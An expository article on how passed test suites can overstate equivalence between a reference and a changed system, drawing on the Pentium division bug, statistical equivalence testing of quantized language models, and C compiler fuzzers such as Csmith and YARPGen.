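# Equivalence claims that pass synthetic tests and fail on naturally occurring inputs

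## What an equivalence claim says and what a passed test suite shows

An equivalence claim is the statement that, over a stated set of inputs, a changed system can replace an older one without a difference that matters. Engineers make such claims when they upgrade a compiler, rewrite a program in another language, speed up graphics processor code, or move to a new version of a language model. The older system, which people already trust, is the *reference*, and the changed one is the *candidate*. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes a practice at Google of running the old version of the code (the reference) and the new version (the candidate) on the same input.

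The evidence for an equivalence claim is usually a set of test inputs on which the two systems agreed. Some are *synthetic inputs*, which a person, a program or a model makes for testing, such as a pair of random numbers to divide. Others are *natural inputs*, which arise in ordinary use, such as two figures that an accountant divides in a spreadsheet. Two systems can agree on many synthetic inputs and still differ on natural ones, and the reverse also happens. A fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994, set off an early and unusually well-documented argument about how much the choice of inputs matters.

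### The Pentium division fault

The Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers about twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486, because it worked out two binary digits of the quotient per step instead of one. It looked up each step's result in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far to select the entry. Five entries held 0 instead of 2, and later steps could not correct the error in the few divisions that reached one of them. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, proved that a calculation can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly beneath it in the table, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones at fixed positions in its binary form.

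Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, ran into the fault in his research while summing the reciprocals of twin primes (primes that differ by two) on several machines. According to his *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), in October 1994 the totals from a Pentium and a 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain, and he traced the gap to the reciprocal of a single number, 824,633,702,441. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry, Intel's own testing had already found the fault that May, and the company had quietly corrected the design while judging the problem trivial.

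In *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, Sharangpani and Barton (1994) argued for Intel that about one division in 9 billion goes wrong if every bit pattern is equally likely in the numerator and the denominator. Intel also assumed that an average spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day. That user would see an error about once every 9 million days, which Intel published as 27,000 years (the arithmetic gives about 25,000).

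IBM, which sold Pentium computers and also had a competing processor, suspended its Pentium sales on 12 December and released its own analysis. IBM Research (1994) rejected both of Intel's assumptions. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3, and the binary form of the result contains a long run of ones. Such a run puts a divisor at risk when it follows one of five opening bit patterns. IBM counted divisors with 32 ones in that position. Uniformly random bits produce one about once in 13 billion tries, but simple arithmetic on short decimal numbers, such as prices, produced one between once in 3,000 and once in 250. IBM settled on 1 in 1,000 and multiplied it by 1 in 100,000, the chance that the numerator is also a bad one, to get one wrong answer in 100 million divisions. At that rate, 15 minutes of continuous recalculation a day, or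 4.2 million divisions, would produce an error every 24 days.

*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) describes two experiments with division on the Pentium. In the first, a program started with a database containing only the number 1. It repeatedly picked entries at random, added, subtracted, multiplied or divided them, and put the results back. Of roughly 50 million divisions, 12 were wrong, or about one in 4 million. Pratt then tested what he called "bruised integers", dividing pairs of whole numbers up to 100 after subtracting a millionth from each. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. For example, the Pentium returned 0.333329 for 4.999999/14.999999, but the correct answer is 0.33333329.

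IBM's figure drew heavy criticism. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, pointed out that whole numbers are the most common operands and cannot trigger the fault directly, and that a recalculating spreadsheet mostly repeats divisions it has already done. He considered IBM's rate an extreme upper bound. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), an archived note from 1994, explains when Intel's assumption holds. Operations like square roots and logarithms produce digits that look random, so most scientific work soon resembles Intel's model. Elementary arithmetic on short decimals does not fit the model because it produces repeating digits. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (1994) reported a third estimate, from the magazine PC Week, that people who frequently divide large numbers could see an error as often as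 every 44 days.

Nicely himself sided mostly with Intel. He pointed out that nobody else had noticed the error after more than a year of use by roughly a million people. He also said that a reward for catching it on two public machines at his workplace, without using a contrived example, went unclaimed for five years. This is decent evidence that the fault did little harm, but weaker evidence about how often it occurred, because the chip gave no warning and, by Gwennap's account, more than 80% of the errors fell beyond the sixth digit.

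Intel, IBM and Pratt all worked from invented operands. Each of their error rates is plausible for the operands used, but they disagreed about which operands resembled a customer's work. In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt said the rate could range from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the application. Edelman thought that evaluating the risk to users "may very well be infeasible". Intel stopped arguing in December and replaced the chips for anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

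### Generators, oracles and differential testing

A *generator* is a program or model that produces synthetic inputs. Every generator defines a probability distribution over inputs, even if its author never wrote one down. For example, drawing random bit patterns defines a very different distribution over pairs of numbers than Pratt's random arithmetic does.

An *interaction* is a failure that occurs only when two or more features of the input, its history or its environment are present together. The Pentium fault is one, since an at-risk divisor causes an error only with a matching numerator. Interactions make failure rates hard to estimate from the frequency of each feature alone. IBM multiplied the two chances as if they were independent, but its own tests found that bad numerators, like at-risk divisors, cluster near whole numbers. With 19.4 − 10.4 as the divisor and a numerator between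 6 and 6.01, the chance of an error rose to about 1 in 1,000. A calculation that produces a near-integer divisor may well produce a near-integer numerator too.

Testing also requires a rule for deciding whether an output is right, called a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. A simple oracle for division multiplies the quotient by the divisor and checks that the result equals the dividend. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying back should return 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579.

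Most programs have no such convenient check. *Differential testing* instead runs the same input through two systems and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault, as Nicely did with his Pentium and his 486. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand, but the method can't detect a mistake that both systems share. Bill McKeeman developed it for compilers at the computer maker DEC, using generated programs as inputs to different compilers, or to one compiler at different settings.

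Not all the compiler developers welcomed these failures. Paul W. (2024), who worked on DEC's compilers, recalled that most of the failing programs contained code no human would write. One had 100 nested parentheses and overflowed a table with room for 50, and a developer with customers waiting could reasonably ask whether that deserved a day's work. But he also remembered that fixing a bug reported by a customer sometimes made several of the generated failures disappear, so the strange programs had been triggering faults that ordinary programs triggered too. He added that even in the 1980s, programs also generated code, which could be just as bizarre.

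### Correct for one input

For compilers, "no difference that matters" has an exact meaning, one input at a time. Let S be a source program and T the target program that the compiler makes from it. Write S(x) for the set of results that the programming language allows S to produce on input x, and T(x) for the set of results that T may produce on the actual machine. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, call the compilation correct with respect to x if

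T(x) ⊆ S(x)

Every result of the target program is one that the source program allows. This relation is called *refinement*, and it does not require the target to produce every result the source allows. The C language does not fix which of two function calls in a sum runs first. If one call prints "a" and the other prints "b", then S(x) contains both "ab" and "ba". If the compiled program always prints "ab", the compiler has dropped a permitted result but is still correct for that input. If the compiled program prints "aa", the compiler has silently produced code that behaves in a way the source program does not allow, which is called a *miscompilation*.

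An equivalence claim for the compiled program means that T(x) ⊆ S(x) for every x in some set X. A test suite with inputs x₁, …, xₙ checks this only for those n inputs. If T can behave differently from run to run, the suite checks even less, because each run produces only one member of T(x). Testing a compiler also involves two kinds of input, the program it compiles and the data that program later reads. Even testing one compiled program on all possible data would leave every other program untested.

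A fault inside a system need not break the relation. Marcozzi and colleagues distinguish a compilation fault, which is a wrong step inside the compiler, from the miscompilation failure that may result. A wrong step that affects only code a later stage deletes causes no failure. The Pentium also had harmless faults. *Intel's $475 million error* counts 16 missing table entries, of which Intel reported five, and the other 11 don't affect any division.

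### What a clean run bounds

A passed test can support a conclusion about untested inputs if the tests are a random sample. Suppose a generator draws n inputs independently from a distribution P, and the candidate fails on a fraction p of the inputs that P produces. The chance that all n pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5% and take logarithms:

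n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n independent draws from P produce no failures, the failure rate under P is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand draws without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

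The rule requires that the draws be independent and that the oracle catch every failure. Gwennap's complaint about recalculating spreadsheets is essentially about independence, since a spreadsheet that performs one division a thousand times has tested that division once. A suite of hand-picked cases is not a random sample from any distribution, so the rule gives no bound for it, however many cases pass.

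Even when those conditions are met, the bound applies only to P. Let F be the set of inputs on which the candidate fails. F depends only on the candidate, but the failure rate under P is the total probability that P places on F, and another distribution Q can place far more there. Suppose a tester runs one billion random divisions on a faulty Pentium. At Intel's rate, the run has about an 89% chance of showing no failures, in which case the tester can correctly state that the failure rate on random operands is below 3 in a billion. On Pratt's bruised integers, the same chip fails about once in 400 divisions, more than 800,000 times the bound. Extending the bound to bruised integers requires a further fact about the two distributions, such as a limit on how much more likely any given input is among bruised integers than among random operands.

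### Three ways a pass can mislead

The test environment may differ from the real one. The student and standard professional versions of Mathematica, Wolfram Research's mathematics program, did not use the Pentium's division hardware, so no test of them could have shown the fault. The enhanced professional version for Windows did use it, but Mathematica often rearranged an expression before evaluating it, and users who typed in the failing examples from the newspapers called to ask why they saw no error. The error also disappeared when Nicely switched off the chip's floating-point unit.

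The oracle may be too lenient. If a computer displays 3.0 for 4.1 − 1.1, a tester who compares only displayed values will miss the error in the stored value. A comparison at four significant digits would also have missed the worst known Pentium error, because the correct quotient of 4,195,835 and 3,145,727 and the faulty one both round to 1.334.

The inputs may also be the wrong ones. This problem deserves the most attention because it is the hardest to see from a test report. A reviewer can read the comparison rule and check the list of machines and settings, but a log of passed tests contains no entry for an input that nobody thought of. Pratt drew this lesson from the Pentium. If the designers believed that the table could do without those five entries because no division would ever reach them, they had no reason to write a test for them. Pratt thought randomly generated cases had a better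 chance of reaching them, and Edelman pointed to a tester by the numerical analyst William Kahan that does better by choosing operands at and near the boundaries between regions of the table. By the rule of three, about 26 billion plain random divisions give a 95% chance of hitting the fault. They take less than four hours at two million divisions a second, which Pratt gives as the maximum for a 90-megahertz Pentium. Wolfram Research's large routine test battery had not hit the fault once, and no Mathematica user had reported meeting it in actual work.

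## Stating the claim: which inputs, which outputs, how much difference

The claim that a new version is equivalent to the old one can't be tested until it specifies which inputs it covers, how to compare the outputs, and how large a difference is acceptable. For example, whether a faulty Pentium matches a sound chip depends on which divisions are included, how the quotients are compared, and how large an error matters.

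### Inputs, outputs and margin

The inputs should form a population that someone could sample at random, such as "messages that users sent to the service in October, each counted as often as it arrived". "A wide range of tasks" doesn't define such a population, because two people could draw entirely different samples that both fit the description.

The strictest claim is that the outputs are identical byte for byte. This standard suits a rewritten file parser, but even an unchanged language model often fails it. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different hardware may add in a different order. *SHq* (2026) studies *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. Repeating one quantization run a week later on the same type of graphics processor reproduced every number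 exactly, but other types of processor gave slightly different results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified model on two machines with random sampling switched off, and the texts diverged after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words).

For numerical code, engineers usually set a tolerance instead, such as a relative error of one part in a million.

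Chat models normally choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can give different replies. An equivalence claim about them can require the same distribution, meaning that every possible reply is as likely from the candidate as from the reference. A looser claim requires only that the candidate's replies be no worse in quality.

The choice can change the verdict. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call a compressed model "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original's own variation from run to run. Their stricter standard, "distribution-lossless", concerns the probabilities p(k) and q(k) that the original and the compressed model give to each possible next token k. The overlap between the two is

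Σ min(p(k), q(k))

If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the compressed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.9. The standard requires an average of at least 0.99. Helcig and colleagues met the looser standard with as few as 3.3 bits per stored number, depending on the model, but needed 5 to 6 bits for the stricter one. A 4-bit model can therefore be lossless under the looser standard but not under the stricter one.

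The scoring program is also part of the claim. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text. Measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, rose from 23% to 57% on the same outputs.

The *equivalence margin* is the largest difference that the tester will treat as unimportant. The tester has to set it before the test, because anyone who picks it afterwards can make it wide enough to cover the result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the standard from drug testing, where two drugs count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Software has no such convention. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model matched its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance,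 and 10 relied on words like "negligible" without a number. A tester who can't justify any particular margin can report the tightest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, but somebody still has to decide whether it is tight enough.

### No significant difference

Testers often support an equivalence claim by reporting that they found no statistically significant difference. The usual significance test calculates how surprising the data would be if the two systems were equal. Unsurprising data may mean that the systems are equal, or that the test was too small to show a difference. Tomek and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the heart rates of two small groups. The comparison gives p = 0.28, which many papers would report as "no difference", but the data can't rule out a gap larger than the example's margin of 3 beats per minute.

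Treating a non-significant difference as equivalence also makes equivalence easier to claim from a small test, since with few enough inputs almost no difference is statistically significant. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one benchmark. At a margin of 2 percentage points, about 71% of them showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

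Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can make a trivial difference statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports a significant gap between the two languages for four models. None of the gaps exceeds 4.8 percentage points, and the equivalence margin was 10, so the scores still count as equivalent.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard remedy reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the difference is too large and tries to reject that assumption in both directions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the procedure, known as *two one-sided tests*. Call the true average difference Δ and the margin m. The two assumptions to reject are

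Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m

Suppose the tester runs n inputs through both systems and scores each pair of outputs. The differences have an average d and a standard deviation s, so the standard error of the average is SE = s/√n. The two test statistics are

t₁ = (d + m)/SE and t₂ = (d − m)/SE

In a large sample, the tester rejects the first assumption at the 5% level if t₁ is above 1.65, and the second if t₂ is below −1.65. The tester can declare equivalence only after rejecting both. A more convenient way to apply this rule is to check that the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.65 × SE, lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be both below −m and above m.

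Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results: equivalent, different, both (as with the puzzles), or undetermined. If only a loss matters, as in the claim "no worse in quality", the tester needs just the first of the two tests.

### A worked example: one model at 4 bits and at 3

Kaplan used this procedure to compare several ways of making a language model cheaper to run, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct), with no indication of which version had produced it. The margin, chosen beforehand, was 0.3 points.

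The unmodified model answered every prompt twice. Each modified version answered once, and its score was its rating minus the average of the two original ratings. Because the two original replies come from the same distribution, the average difference between their ratings should be zero whatever the judge's biases. The measured difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The two ratings often differed on single prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Most of this variation came from the model, since re-rating an identical text produced a standard deviation of only 0.26 per rating. Narrowing the intervals would therefore take more prompts, since a better judge would hardly help.

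A second null condition tested the software. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that, rounding aside, leaves the output distribution unchanged. Any loss would therefore point to a bug, and this check exposed two during development. In the final run, the result was +0.05 on Qwen. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.14 with an interval that just excluded zero, and Kaplan could not find the cause.

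An instrument that always reads zero would pass both checks, so Kaplan added two positive controls, versions of the model that skip many of its layers. These versions had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work. This time they lost 1.07 and 1.67 points, in the right order but well above the predictions. Kaplan attributes the larger losses to random sampling and a harder set of problems.

The 4-bit version averaged +0.01 over 220 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The standard error is therefore 0.057, and the two statistics are 5.5 and −5.1, both far above 1.65 in magnitude. The 90% interval runs from −0.08 to +0.10, well inside the margin, so it passed. The 3-bit version lost 0.70 points, with an interval from −0.83 to −0.57, and clearly failed.

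### How the mix of prompts changes the verdict

The 220 prompts came from five domains, and the average loss at 3 bits hides large differences between them.

| Domain | Prompts | Qwen, 4-bit | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 40 | +0.09 | −0.46 | −1.49 |
| Short Python functions | 60 | −0.06 | −0.84 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 40 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
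| Chinese prose | 40 | −0.16 | −0.91 | −2.02 |
| Hard multi-step problems | 40 | +0.24 | −1.11 | −1.86 |
| All | 220 | +0.01 | −0.70 | −1.84 |

On Qwen, 3-bit quantization cost about 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on the multi-step problems, which are mostly mathematics. If a service receives a share w of its prompts from each domain, its expected loss is the sum of each share times that domain's loss. For a homework service with 90% arithmetic and 10% English prose, this gives

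0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.46 ≈ 0.13

The 90% interval for that mix runs from about −0.28 to +0.03, so the 3-bit model that failed on Kaplan's mix would pass on this one. With 20% prose, the interval reaches −0.31 and the result becomes undetermined. A service split evenly between Python functions and hard problems would lose about 0.98 points.

This calculation assumes that a service's arithmetic prompts resemble Kaplan's, which were made for testing. The weights also can't carry over between models, since the loss was largest on code for Llama and on the hard problems for Qwen. The judge had little room to measure arithmetic, because Qwen's original answers already scored 7 on every arithmetic prompt. A separate check of the final answers supports the small loss on arithmetic, since the 3-bit model matched the original on 39 of 40.

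The 4-bit model's pass also applies only to the prompt mix as a whole. Kaplan's summary extends it to Chinese, but the 90% interval for the 40 Chinese prompts runs from about −0.38 to +0.06, which goes past the lower limit of the margin. The interval for the hard problems goes past the upper limit. Someone certifying the 4-bit model for a Chinese-language service would need to test it on more Chinese prompts.

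### Answers that change in both directions

A small average difference can also hide large changes to individual outputs. If one reply in 25 fell from 7 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.24 points, inside Kaplan's margin. Ruling out rare failures takes a different calculation and usually many more inputs. Gains can also offset losses in the average. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted *flips*, answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

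Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly balance, even though a disturbed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. This is because wrong answers change more easily. Dutta and colleagues found that when a model answers wrongly, its top two options tend to have similar probabilities, so a small disturbance can swap them. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on the MMLU benchmark changed, against 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers typically become right, which is enough to roughly offset the losses.

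Later work has made flips harder to interpret. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model again and 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the serving software or the hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. They also tested two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, and the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points. The flip rates are similar, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from the direction of the flips. In the second version, about 1,240 of 25,282 answers got worse and 1,040 got better. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided towards losses would occur about once in 60,000 times. This comparison, a one-sided version of McNemar's test, detected losses as small as 0.3 percentage points.

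Dutta et al. and Kübler et al. disagree partly because they have different output relations in mind. A claim of "no worse in quality" depends on the direction of the flips. For a customer who has built a product around particular answers, the total number of flips also matters, provided it is compared with the total for two runs of the original model. On Kaplan's hard problems, the unmodified model matched its own earlier result on only 31 of 40 prompts, while the 4-bit version matched that earlier result on 35.

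Singh shows that cancellation is routine. Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median share of flipped answers was 12%, more than five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was exactly the same before and after in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those.

Flips also determine how large an equivalence test has to be. If a share f of answers flips and the true change in accuracy is zero, a test with an 80% chance of passing needs about

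n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f / m²

questions. With MMLU's typical 14% of flips and a margin of 2 percentage points, that comes to about 3,000, and halving the margin quadruples it. Singh gives 2,164 for the same case, but that figure uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which allows for a chance miss on one side only. Lakens's formula allows for both. With 2,164 questions, a truly equivalent model would pass only about 60% of the time.

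### Testing for the same distribution

Customers who reach a model over the internet often can't see what the provider is running, and many tasks have no right answers to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared the replies themselves. The tester collects about 10 replies per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and about 10 from the service. The similarity k of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. With y and y′ from the trusted copy and z and z′ from the service, the distance between the two is

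D = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

If the distributions are the same, replies resemble each other as much across the two sources as within each one, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sources many times and recompute D each time.

In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The results again depended on the prompts. Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

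A pass still means only that the test found no difference. The test also sets no margin for acceptable differences, so with enough replies it would flag a harmless change. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between D and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. More recent methods mostly make detection cheaper or more robust. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that checks where each token from the service ranks among the probabilities given by a local copy of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, and cuts the cost to a thirtieth of that of the next best method with the same limited access. These prompts are good for detecting changes, but because the method picks them for their sensitivity, they can't show how much ordinary users would notice. *AgentProv* (2026) compares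 which of several interchangeable software tools a model chooses, on the theory that a provider's added instructions change the model's wording more than its choices.

Detecting a change doesn't show how much it matters, so a tester who cares about quality has to measure it directly. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between its measures of drift and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but extreme drift coincided with falling success rates on longer command-line tasks. On Qwen, Kaplan found a rank correlation of only 0.19 between the probability overlap for each 3-bit reply and the judged loss.

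### Rewriting a claim

Singh proposes that every claim about a compressed model should come with a margin, a paired test at that margin, the number of flips, the sample size achieved and required, and the individual results. A typical announcement has none of these:

> The 4-bit model is equivalent to the original, with negligible loss of quality across a wide range of tasks.

No result could refute this, because its author can always call a loss negligible or a failed task unrepresentative. A testable version might read:

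> For English messages that users sent to the service in October 2026, the 4-bit model's replies are on average less than 0.3 points worse than the original's on a 7-point scale. We will draw 400 of these messages at random. The original will answer each one twice and the 4-bit model once, at the settings used in production, and a fixed version of the judge will rate the replies without being told which model wrote them. The claim passes if the 90% interval for the average difference lies entirely above −0.3 and fails if it lies entirely below. If the interval includes −0.3, the result is inconclusive and the original stays in service.

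If the ratings vary about as much as they did for Kaplan's 4-bit model, the interval will extend about 0.07 points to either side of the average. A model with a true loss of 0.1 points would then almost certainly pass, and one with a true loss of 0.5 would almost certainly fail.

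## Checking what a test generator can produce: the case of C compilers

When a program passes every synthetic test, the result bounds its failure rate only under the test generator's own distribution, so anyone relying on it needs to know what the generator can produce. C compilers are the best-documented case. Since about 2008, researchers have tested the same few compilers with one generator after another, and others have measured how much the bugs they found matter to ordinary software.

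### How Csmith builds a program

Csmith generates random C programs for testing compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, most of them with Csmith in the open-source compilers GCC and LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others.

The hard part of writing such a generator is avoiding *undefined behaviour*. The C standard lists 191 kinds of error, such as reading past the end of an array, after which a program may do anything. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson describe a function that prints a warning if the square of a 32-bit integer is negative. The square of one million doesn't fit in 32 bits, and ordinary processors wrap it round to a negative number. The function prints the warning when compiled without optimization, but prints nothing when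 compiled with it, because the C standard lets the compiler treat overflow as impossible and delete the check. Both results are correct. In the notation T(x) ⊆ S(x), the set S(x) contains every possible result in this case, so no compiler can violate it. A disagreement between compilers therefore reveals a fault only if the program has no undefined behaviour.

Csmith deals with this while it builds the program:

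1. It invents some record types, each with a random number of fields.
2. Starting from a single function, it picks a construct, such as an assignment or a loop, from a table of probabilities. It picks again if the construct is illegal at that point.
3. It chooses the variables and functions that the construct needs, or creates new ones.
4. It analyses the new piece of code for undefined behaviour. If the piece is safe, Csmith keeps it, and otherwise deletes it and tries something else.
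5. When the function is complete, it adds a main program that calls the function and prints a checksum of the global variables.

A test script then compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimization settings, and compares the checksums. If two compilers give the same checksum and a third gives a different one, the third is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong answer. One bug they found, in a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of two small integers so that 1 came out greater than 255.

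### What Csmith leaves out

The 2011 paper lists the most important features that Csmith could not generate: strings, dynamic memory allocation, floating-point numbers, unions (variables that can hold different types of value in the same memory), recursion and function pointers. A compiler that got every floating-point division wrong could therefore have passed any number of Csmith tests. Even-Mendoza and colleagues describe a later version that generates unions. Anyone relying on Csmith would need to check whether it generates the other five features in the version and settings they use.

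Yang and colleagues left out other things on purpose, because they were mainly looking for bugs in the optimizer. For example, Csmith doesn't add redundant parentheses, since compilers strip them out before optimization begins. It would not have found the table overflow that 100 nested parentheses caused at DEC.

The precautions against undefined behaviour also leave their mark on every program. Csmith wraps risky arithmetic in a safety check. Instead of dividing x by y, the program calls a small function that returns

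y == 0 ? x : x / y

which means x if y is zero, and x / y otherwise. Optimizers contain many rules for simplifying neighbouring operations, and some of these rules can't apply when a check surrounds each operation. Loops are restricted too. Li, Theodoridis and Su (2024), in *Boosting Compiler Testing by Injecting Real-world Code*, point out that all Csmith loops run between constant limits. They contrast this with a loop from the FreeBSD operating system that reads bytes until it meets one below 128, so that the data decide when it stops. That loop helped them find a miscompilation in LLVM. Finally, Csmith programs take no input, so each one follows a single path from start to finish.

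Within these limits, 80 probabilities control the mix of constructs. Yang and colleagues tuned them by hand until the programs "look right". They also measured the effect of program size by counting the distinct compiler crashes they could provoke in 24 hours. Programs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, averaging 81 kilobytes, provoked the most. They attribute this partly to large programs containing far more combinations of features. A tester who kept programs short to make failures easier to read would have missed many of these crashes.

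Measuring code coverage, the share of the compiler's own code that the tests execute, would not have revealed any of this. GCC's test suite executed 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that only to 75.58%. The random programs mostly ran the same lines as the existing tests, but in combinations that exposed new bugs.

### Generation policies in YARPGen

YARPGen, a later generator from the University of Utah and Intel, avoids the safety checks. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, explain that YARPGen works out the value of every variable as it writes the program. If an addition would overflow, YARPGen replaces it with a subtraction, which is safe for those values. This approach leaves out a different set of features. The main 2020 version generated no function calls, strings, dynamic memory or pointer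 arithmetic, and handled loops and floating-point numbers only in experimental form.

The other new idea was *generation policies*, which skew the random choices to trigger particular optimizations. For example, LLVM can rewrite (x − 1) − y as ~y + x, where ~ flips every bit of y. A generator that drew constants uniformly from all 64-bit numbers would almost never produce the 1 required for this rewrite. YARPGen therefore favours small constants and constants near the largest and smallest possible integers. It also reuses earlier constants and expressions, and builds some expressions from a limited set of operators, such as only bitwise ones. At the start of each program it redraws 23 of its settings, so one program might give 85% of its variables the smallest integer type and the next only 3%. This is a finer-grained form of swarm testing, which switches whole language features on and off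 at random.

To measure the effect of these policies, Livinskii and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 LLVM crashes that YARPGen had found, both with the policies on and with them off. Thirteen did not recur within 72 hours on a 32-thread machine. Of the other nine, four appeared only with the policies on, though two of those appeared just once. No crash appeared only with the policies off, but one was nearly five times as frequent with them off (27,922 occurrences against 5,843). Because a policy that makes some patterns more common makes others rarer, the researchers suggest switching the policies off for part of the testing.

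YARPGen found 83 bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. A second version added loops. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2023), in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, describe policies for patterns that unguided random choices seldom produce. One such pattern is the stencil, a loop common in image processing that computes each element from its neighbours:

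out[i] = (in[i − 1] + in[i] + in[i + 1]) / 3

Compilers have special optimizations for such loops, and a generator that never produces one can't test them. The second version found another 122 bugs, including 66 in GCC and 28 in LLVM.

### A million clean tests

Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through ten successive versions of LLVM. Version 2.4 miscompiled 7.5% of them, and version 2.8 only 0.0002%. Part of the improvement came from LLVM's developers fixing bugs that Csmith had found. This process continued, and Even-Mendoza and colleagues report that by July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, had run a million tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or miscompilation.

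By the rule of three, such a run implies that LLVM's failure rate on Csmith programs is below about 3 in a million. But researchers kept finding bugs with other methods. Even-Mendoza and colleagues modified Csmith to relax some of its restrictions at random and remove the arithmetic checks that a given program turned out not to need. They then used separate tools to discard programs with undefined behaviour. This cut the output from about 346 usable programs an hour to 215, but exposed seven new miscompilations: five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. Intensive testing of the same compilers with ordinary Csmith had found none.

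Even-Mendoza and colleagues describe compilers in this state as "immune" to the generator. Developers fix the faults a generator reaches, so the remaining faults are increasingly those it can't reach or reaches very rarely. After years of these fixes, a clean result still holds for the generator's programs, but it provides less and less evidence about any others. LLVM has reportedly become immune to the first YARPGen as well.

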